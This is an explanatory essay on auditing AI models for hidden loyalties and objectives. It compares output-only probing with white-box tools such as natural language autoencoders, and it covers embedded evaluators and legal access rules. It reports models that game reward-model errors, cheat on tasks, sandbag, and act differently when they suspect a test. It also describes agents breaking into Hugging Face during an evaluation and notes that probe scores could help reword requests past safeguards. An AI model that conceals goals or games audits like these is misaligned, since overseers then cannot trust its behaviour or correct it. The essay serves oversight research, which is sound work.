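Lamerton and Roger tested five output-only techniques: asking directly, prefilling the reply, prefilling a private notepad, completing raw text, and letting the model write the user's turns. For each technique and level of knowledge, they wrote ten prompts and sampled three replies to each. They varied what the auditor knew:

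| What the auditor knows | Detection rate across techniques and main models |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The views that activate this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician who benefits | 0–17% |

There were no detections in 3,150 replies from the three main models, a variant trained without counterexamples, and three more trained on a smaller share of harmful examples. Even an auditor who knew which kind of user to imitate found nothing without knowing the politician.

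Once the auditor knew the politician, asking directly worked best, succeeding in 7–17% of replies on the main models and the variant. On the three models with diluted training data, no technique exceeded about 3%. The samples are small. A rate of 17% is 5 replies out of 30, and a result of 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

Automated audits with Petri did no better at the three lowest levels of knowledge, where scores for the loyal models were close to those for untrained ones. When the researchers gave Petri both the politician's identity and the views that activated the loyalty, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40–50% of audits of the three main models. But the untrained version of the smallest model gave similar replies in 70% of audits, so an auditor would need to compare a model with its untrained version to interpret a positive result.

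An auditor can change the politician's name and compare how often the model gives loyal replies. On the 7-billion-parameter model, an auditor who knew everything and used the five techniques got loyal replies 18% of the time for the real politician and 4–8% of the time for four others. The number of audits needed to test every combination this way grows quickly. With 50 possible beneficiaries and 20 possible sets of activating views, auditing each pair 20 times would take 20,000 audits.

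Some arithmetic shows why a narrow behaviour is hard to find by chance. If a behaviour appears in a share p of replies to an auditor's prompts, the probability of seeing it at least once in N replies is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 meets the conditions and the model then misbehaves 70% of the time. Each prompt then has a probability p = 0.00007 of revealing the behaviour, and a batch of 100 has a 0.7% chance. The auditor would need about 43,000 prompts for a 95% chance. Knowing the politician matters so much because a good hint raises p.

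Lamerton and Roger did not test probes, SAEs or any other white-box method on these models, so their result doesn't show that internal access would have revealed the loyalty. They suggest that it might have, because other researchers had used simple probes to detect models with hidden triggers. But a probe reads hidden embeddings from particular texts, and if none of those texts activates the loyalty, the probe may have little to detect.

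Their experiment also searched with only ten handwritten prompts per technique, far fewer than the batches of up to 100 that worked in AuditBench. The models showed the loyalty less reliably in Petri's conversations than in ones resembling their training data, even when Petri had all the relevant information. Part of the failure may therefore come from models having learned the behaviour too narrowly to show it in an audit.

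The method that did find signs of the loyalty at low cost examined training data, which API customers usually can't see either. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 examples from each of several data sets for how concerning they were. Where one example in eight was harmful, five of the seven top-rated examples were harmful. Where one in 32 was harmful, one of the three top-rated examples was. These samples are tiny, but a single suspicious example could be enough to start an investigation.

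### Reading a hidden motive in words

The tool that revealed Claude Opus 4.6's unspoken suspicions of being tested is a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one of a newer group of white-box methods. An NLA translates a hidden embedding into a few paragraphs of text and then tries to rebuild the embedding from that text (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

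An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a hidden embedding h and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a vector ĥ. Training makes the average squared distance between the two as small as possible:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

If the description leaves out something important about h, the reconstructor can't recover it, so the verbaliser learns to include more. The researchers measure success as the share of variation explained. They divide the loss by the embeddings' average squared distance from their mean, then subtract the result from 1. If the loss is 0.15 and that average is 0.5, the share is 0.7. The NLAs they evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8.

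This formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries of ordinary text, which gives the verbaliser a readable style. The descriptions still contain many false details. One about a text on Korean historical records named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims are more reliable when they concern a text's general theme rather than specific details, or when they recur across neighbouring tokens.

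Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs help an auditor find a planted motive. Their target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. These habits all exploited supposed errors in reward models, which score a model's replies during training. The auditing agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it found that the target knew its habits exploited documented errors of this kind.

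Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the target's training data, the agent succeeded in 12–15% of runs with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) didn't reliably help. They showed features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

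The NLA did not significantly increase the number of habits the agent found. The agent could observe many of these habits by talking to the model, as an API customer could. The hidden embeddings helped the agent discover why the model had them. In Anthropic's earlier game with the same hidden objective, four human teams had different levels of access to the model and its data, and three found the objective. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, that success depended on access to the training data.

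The same was partly true of the agent. When it could search only the data from the first stage of training, it often found the relevant documents almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help. The choice of layer also mattered. The output of an NLA for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while the output for a layer two-thirds of the way through described individual habits but not what they had in common. An auditor who didn't already know the answer wouldn't know which layer to choose.

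Both parts of an NLA start as copies of the target model, so building one takes the model's weights and enough computing power to train two models of that size. A file of hidden embeddings is not enough. Anthropic has published NLAs for several open models, but an outsider can't build one for Claude.

### When the model suspects a test

In the other experiments, researchers planted a behaviour and tested whether the auditor could elicit it. A model that detects the audit can make this harder by behaving well throughout, which leaves the auditor with transcripts that are accurate but don't show the planted behaviour.

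Anthropic used an NLA to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while writing code, 16% of transcripts showed internal signs of this unspoken suspicion. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems, and below 1% in real conversations on Claude's website.

These percentages are the share of transcripts in which the description of at least one of 50 randomly chosen tokens indicated that the model believed it was in a test. They don't measure how strongly the model believed it. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, this method detected awareness less often than the model stated it in writing, partly because a sample of 50 tokens can easily miss a short remark in a long reply.

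The researchers couldn't check the model's beliefs directly, so they tried to change them. Steering the hidden embeddings towards awareness of being tested raised the awareness measured with the NLA, and steering the other way lowered it. Rewriting the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic lowered the measured awareness or left it unchanged. An outsider can also write more realistic prompts, but can't take the measurement that would show whether they worked.

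An API customer can instead ask the model whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer an internal measurement. The question may lead the model to put together clues it hadn't considered while writing its reply, and a deceptive model could lie.

Suspicion of being tested has since become common in at least some tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems easy to oversee are weakening. In one test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. A model can consider this possibility without believing it or changing its behaviour.

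In its own review of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for cases where the model's awareness of being tested did matter. An investigator with interpretability tools examined the transcripts of automated audits, and a judge gave a high score if the model's internal state connected that awareness to a specific choice. The judge gave high scores to 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company says little about how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much.

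That effect can sometimes be measured without internal access. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

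Any customer can run this comparison, but it shows only the effect of explicitly telling the model about a test. If the model already suspects a test without the extra line, it is suspicious in both conditions, and the difference between them will understate the effect of suspicion. If it considers the possibility of a test in almost every run, an outsider may have no runs without suspicion to compare against. An auditor with write access can try to create such runs by steering against the model's awareness of being tested, then check whether its behaviour gets worse.

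### More searching or more access

AuditBench supports the view that auditors can find planted behaviours from outputs alone if they search well. Its batched tools improved on plain chat by far more than its white-box tools did, and Lamerton and Roger's zero scores came from a much smaller search. Longer searches by stronger agents would probably find some of the behaviours these auditors missed.

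More searching can compensate for a behaviour's rarity, but the rarer the behaviour, the more searching it takes. It does little about a model that behaves differently in tests, because the model may recognise each new prompt as a test too. It also fails when an honest model would have written the same text, as with the underperforming model that imitated a weaker one.

In those cases an auditor has good reason to want internal access, but it isn't yet reliable. AISI's probes detected only one of the two underperforming models, and the agent with an NLA still failed in at least 85% of its runs. Researchers could test directly whether white-box methods can find a narrow loyalty by trying them on the same models, and with the same limited knowledge, as Lamerton and Roger's output-only techniques.

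## Running concept extraction on the developer's side

Outsiders can't read Claude's hidden embeddings because Anthropic doesn't return them, but it could do so without publishing the model's weights. A developer can also run an auditor's probes on its own computers and send back only the results. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this kind of arrangement "de facto white-box" access, because the auditor can run any procedure on the model indirectly but can't copy its parameters. OpenAI did something comparable when it let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through its API. Their data changed a model's weights, but they never saw the weights themselves.

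An auditor can get concept extraction results by sending code to the developer, working in the developer's offices, or asking the developer to run the probes and report the scores. Each option requires the auditor to take something different on trust.

### Sending code to the model

Researchers already send code to open-weight models that are too large for their own machines. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service, lists Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-OSS-20B on its home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, among the models whose internals users can read and change remotely.

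*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that uses Llama 3.1-8B and the prompt "The truth is the". The researcher writes a few lines of code that set three neurons in one layer to 10 and retrieve the model's output. A software library called NNsight records these lines as a graph of which internal values to read, what to calculate from them and which values to overwrite, instead of running them on the researcher's computer. The server receives the graph, runs the model and carries out each instruction when it reaches the relevant layer. It returns only the values the researcher marked to save. In this example, changing the neurons makes the model write "lie" instead of "truth".

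An audit of a closed model could follow the same pattern:

1. The auditor writes the code and tests it on a stand-in. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal to give auditors complete access to mock versions of the model and data for this purpose.
2. The auditor sends the developer the code, labelled prompts for each concept and a set of test prompts.
3. The developer checks that the code returns only what the two sides agreed on.
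4. The developer's machines run the labelled prompts, compute a concept vector for each concept and score the test prompts.
5. The developer returns the scores and keeps the embeddings and the vectors.

NDIF has no equivalent of the third step, and its users can save raw hidden embeddings. Saving them does no harm when anyone can download the model's weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that their service can't offer GPT-4 or Claude, but they think companies could technically adopt the system while keeping their parameters secret, and they encourage companies to do so.

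The auditor has to trust that the developer ran the code on the model it sells and returned the scores unaltered. If the code also returns the model's replies, the auditor can compare them with replies from the public API. This might expose a substituted model, but not altered scores. The auditor can also mix in prompts with known labels, and if the scores don't separate them, something is wrong. A developer could still pass both checks while lowering a few important scores.

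The developer also learns which prompts and concepts the auditor cares about. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the content of a black-box test can train a model to pass it without fixing the underlying fault. The same could happen with a probe, so an auditor would need to hold back some prompts for later.

### What 20 concept scores give away

Suppose an auditor requests scores for 20 concepts on 10,000 prompts of 100 tokens each, from a model the size of Llama 3.1-8B. The developer computes each score from the last token's embedding at one layer. The table compares the size of these scores with the size of other data the developer could return, at two bytes per number or one bit per yes-or-no answer.

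| What the developer returns | Numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A yes or no for each concept and prompt | 200,000 | 25 kB |
| A score for each concept and prompt | 200,000 | 400 kB |
| The last token's embedding at one layer | 41 million | 82 MB |
| Every token's embedding at every layer | 131 billion | 262 GB |

The model's weights take up about 16 GB at the same precision. A 400 kB reply can't contain more than 400 kB of the model, whatever the auditor hides in the code, so stealing all the weights this way would take at least 40,000 requests. The full set of embeddings is 16 times larger than the model.

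Each score is the dot product of an embedding and a concept vector, so 20 scores measure a 4,096-number embedding along 20 directions and leave the other 4,076 unknown. But an auditor who supplies the vectors could repeat the request with different ones and recover the whole embedding. If the embedding is (3, 1), for example, the vector (1, 0) gives 3 and the vector (0, 1) gives 1. For 4,096 numbers, this takes 205 requests of 20 concepts each. To prevent this, the developer has to limit the total number of concepts across all requests that use the same prompts, not just the number in each request. Keeping the vectors secret also helps, because the auditor could then recover the embeddings only up to an unknown change of coordinates.

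Raw embeddings would reveal much more. Their length and number show the model's hidden size and how many layers it has, which some companies treat as trade secrets. They would also help a competitor copy the model, because a smaller model trained on them would have 4,096 numbers to imitate at every layer for each position, rather than the one word it gets from a completion.

An outsider may even be able to reconstruct a model's parameters from the products of its weights and activations, as Casper and colleagues point out. Suppose a component multiplies its input by a 2×2 table W of unknown weights, and an outsider sees that it turns (1, 1) into (3, 1) and (1, −1) into (1, −3). Half the sum of the two outputs is (2, −1), the first column of W, and half their difference is (1, 2), the second column. A component with 4,096 inputs requires 4,096 input-output pairs with linearly independent inputs,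 and 10,000 prompts of 100 tokens supply a million pairs. This calculation doesn't recover whole layers, because they also contain nonlinear steps, but a competitor could try to train a copy of each layer separately.

If a concept score shows how strongly the model represents a request as harmful, an attacker could reword the request until the score drops, and might then get it past the developer's safeguards. This is a reason to restrict scores to vetted auditors, even though the scores reveal very little about the weights.

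When the two sides can't agree on a request, Casper and colleagues suggest that the developer raise an objection and someone else settle it. Limits make the model safer to share but narrow the audit. An auditor with 20 scores per prompt can test 20 ideas. An unsupervised search for unexpected concepts would need many more numbers, and an auditor whose probe failed would have no embeddings to examine to find out why.

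Probes add little computation because they reuse embeddings that the model computes anyway. Building and staffing a secure system is likely to cost more than the computation, because common software for serving models to customers offered no way to inspect the models' internals when Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared the options in 2024. Anthropic had already built a system, Garçon, for its own researchers. Garçon accepts arbitrary code, so each user needs a separate copy of the model. NDIF restricts users to its graphs, so many users can safely share one copy.

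### Working in the developer's offices

An auditor on the developer's premises can work much as the company's own researchers do. The company gives the auditor an account on its systems, where the auditor records hidden embeddings and trains probes, and the auditor takes only the findings off-site. If a probe fails, the auditor can look at the embeddings and try another layer the same day.

Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. To prevent leaks, they recommend rules that financial auditors already follow, such as confidentiality clauses, written terms for each engagement and laws against conflicts of interest. They argue that auditors may pose less risk than a developer's own staff, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. However, they are unsure whether companies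 could enforce these rules on auditors as firmly as on employees without new laws.

Auditors inside a company can also examine models before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outside evaluators often received only the final version, shortly before launch. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during an internal evaluation. Apollo, which tests models for signs of scheming, says testing the final version couldn't have caught such incidents because they arose much earlier in development.

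This arrangement began in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that staff from Accenture, a consulting firm, would evaluate models from inside the company, with access comparable to an employee's. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive similar access. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), METR sent six evaluators, who can publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic.

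On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September.

An auditor on the premises still has to trust that the model on the test machine is the one customers use. The auditor could partly check this by computing a hash of the weights under test (a short code that changes if the file does) and comparing it with the hash of the weights on the production servers. The auditor would still rely on the company to identify those servers correctly and not to withhold a relevant model or record.

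Nobody outside can repeat the auditor's work, so everyone else has to trust the auditor. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They ask that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the companies they assess and disclose the nature of their access. Disclosing access is especially useful for concept extraction, because a reader told only that evaluators had "employee-like access" can't tell whether they ran any probes.

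Funding is another weak point. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluations, and that it said when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better. Under the company's October criteria, evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially. Accenture may be large enough to avoid this, but a small nonprofit in the same position could become dependent.

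### Probes that the developer runs

In the third arrangement, the developer chooses the concepts and prompts, runs the probes and publishes the results. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 worked this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used their own tool to find the model's unspoken suspicions of being tested, and they checked case studies from the audit with other methods. Outsiders can test the tool on open models but can't check the finding about Claude.

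Readers of such a report have to trust the developer at every step, including its choice of which results to leave out. A company could run probes for 50 concepts and publish only the 20 with reassuring scores, and every published number would be correct. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded the general problem in a September 2026 essay about the company's long safety reports, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026), Ball, who grades companies on their documentation, treats this as an admission that a report's length is weak evidence of its completeness.

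An outsider can reduce the problem without access to the model. Before the developer runs any tests, it and the outsider could publish the list of concepts, the threshold for each score and a hash of the test prompts, so that the developer couldn't drop an inconvenient concept unnoticed. Outsiders can also review the finished work, as METR did for several of Anthropic's risk reports in the year before its evaluators began working inside the company. Such a reviewer can find gaps in the reasoning but still relies on the company's measurements.

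### How much access an audit needs

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, every publicly known voluntary outside audit of a leading closed model had been black-box. They argue that such audits can find faults but can't rule them out, because no finite number of queries covers every input a model might receive.

Their example is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor worries that a model gives different answers to conservatives and liberals. An auditor who sees only outputs can only compare the answers each group gets. Access to hidden embeddings also lets the auditor train a classifier to detect which group the user claimed to belong to. If no classifier can detect this, the model has no information it could use to answer the groups differently, which is stronger evidence of equal treatment than any set of matching replies.

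But a failed probe is weaker evidence than this suggests. The information may be at another layer, or in a pattern that a linear classifier can't detect. A successful probe wouldn't prove sycophancy either, since a chatbot that has just read a user's politics will almost certainly represent them, whether or not they affect its answer. To test for that effect, the auditor would also need to change the embeddings and see whether the answer changes.

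Casper and colleagues also argue that a weak audit can do harm by creating trust that the evidence doesn't justify, and that early practice tends to become the norm. They conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had and that closer scrutiny requires more access. They consider white-box access insufficient on its own and also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the results of internal tests.

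Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, cite that paper but ask instead what is the least access that makes an audit meaningful. They consider access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture and the trained model. They think only the trained model gives conclusive evidence, because the same data and procedure can produce models that behave differently. Black-box access is the weakest form of access to a trained model, so they treat it as the minimum.

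They also see advantages in testing a model only by querying it. This exposes no code or private data, and it lets auditors test situations that haven't happened yet. One standard test works on many models and still works if the architecture changes, whereas a probe has to be retrained for each model. Auditors can also easily question an AI system thousands of times, unlike the staff of a hiring department, who could also misreport how they make decisions.

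The last advantage has weakened since 2024. Cen and Alur wrote that black-box audit results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That no longer holds for a model that recognises tests and acts differently in them, and recent Claude models often consider whether they are being tested. The paper lists resistance to manipulation as an open problem, but Cen and Alur had in mind manipulation by companies rather than by models.

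The two positions are compatible, since Cen and Alur say that black-box access isn't always enough. They propose treating an audit as a statistical test to decide how much more access an auditor needs, which requires the law to first set a presumption. Suppose a rule allows a model to give dangerous instructions in response to at most 1 in 1,000 requests of a certain kind. If the law presumes that the model complies, the auditor has to find enough failures to prove otherwise, and the developer gains nothing by offering more access. If the law presumes the opposite, the developer has to supply the evidence.

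Outputs would be enough to test this rule. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, the chance of 2,995 randomly chosen requests all passing would be less than 5%, so a clean result would justify rejecting the presumption. No number of replies could justify accepting the claim that a model never suspects a test without saying so, because that claim is about hidden embeddings. If a law presumed that claim false until proven, the developer would have a reason to let auditors run probes.

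Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a similar approach for auditors inside companies, recommending that they try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. The claim being tested then determines what access the evaluators need. Apollo warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack that access or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

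### Legal powers and voluntary offers

The European Union has the clearest legal power to demand access. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the provider's documents don't settle whether it complies or if the model may pose systemic risks. The Commission can request access through an API or by other technical means, including source code. Providers that refuse can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers. Article 92 is worded broadly enough to cover a request to run probes, but it doesn't mention hidden embeddings, and independent auditors have no right of access under it unless the Commission appoints them.

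The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, to its written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The exception is a model similar to one already judged safe. Companies can provide this access through an API, on their premises, on hardware they supply or by publishing the weights. An API that returns only text could therefore satisfy the commitment.

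In the United States, the main proposals have come from AI companies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a policy framework from June 2026, would have developers engage at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of their evaluations and risk reports. It calls for governments and industry to ensure that evaluators have "sufficient access" to models, and also describes model weights as valuable targets for attackers, including states.

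Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further in November and outlined legislation based on five principles: testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, risk assessments, limits on how fast AI can take over its own development, and a slower pace at the frontier. The proposal is not law. Anthropic has begun to follow parts of it voluntarily, so it could stop doing so.

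None of this guarantees that an outsider will ever run a probe on a closed model. "Employee-like access" is a vague standard, because some Anthropic employees, such as interpretability researchers, can read Claude's activations, while others have no reason to. In its September announcement about Accenture, Anthropic said that no standards yet exist for what information embedded evaluators should have. Goodfire's involvement at OpenAI makes some internal access plausible, since Goodfire specialises in reading activations. But public cases of outside evaluators receiving hidden embeddings or probe scores from a closed commercial model are still hard to find. AISI ran the probes in its sandbagging study on models it had prepared itself, and noted that the promising methods require deeper access than external evaluators often get.

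Developers already use their models' internals for everyday monitoring. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team now concentrates on safety work that could pay off within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less effective as models write down less of their thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

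Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are built on tools for translating activations into text, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Outside auditors who work only from text depend on evidence that Lindsey expects to deteriorate, and they can't measure how often the internal monitors miss something or raise a false alarm.

Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give embedded evaluators access to systems and data comparable to what its internal risk assessment teams have. If those teams can see the monitors' scores and the activations behind them, the evaluators should be able to see them too.
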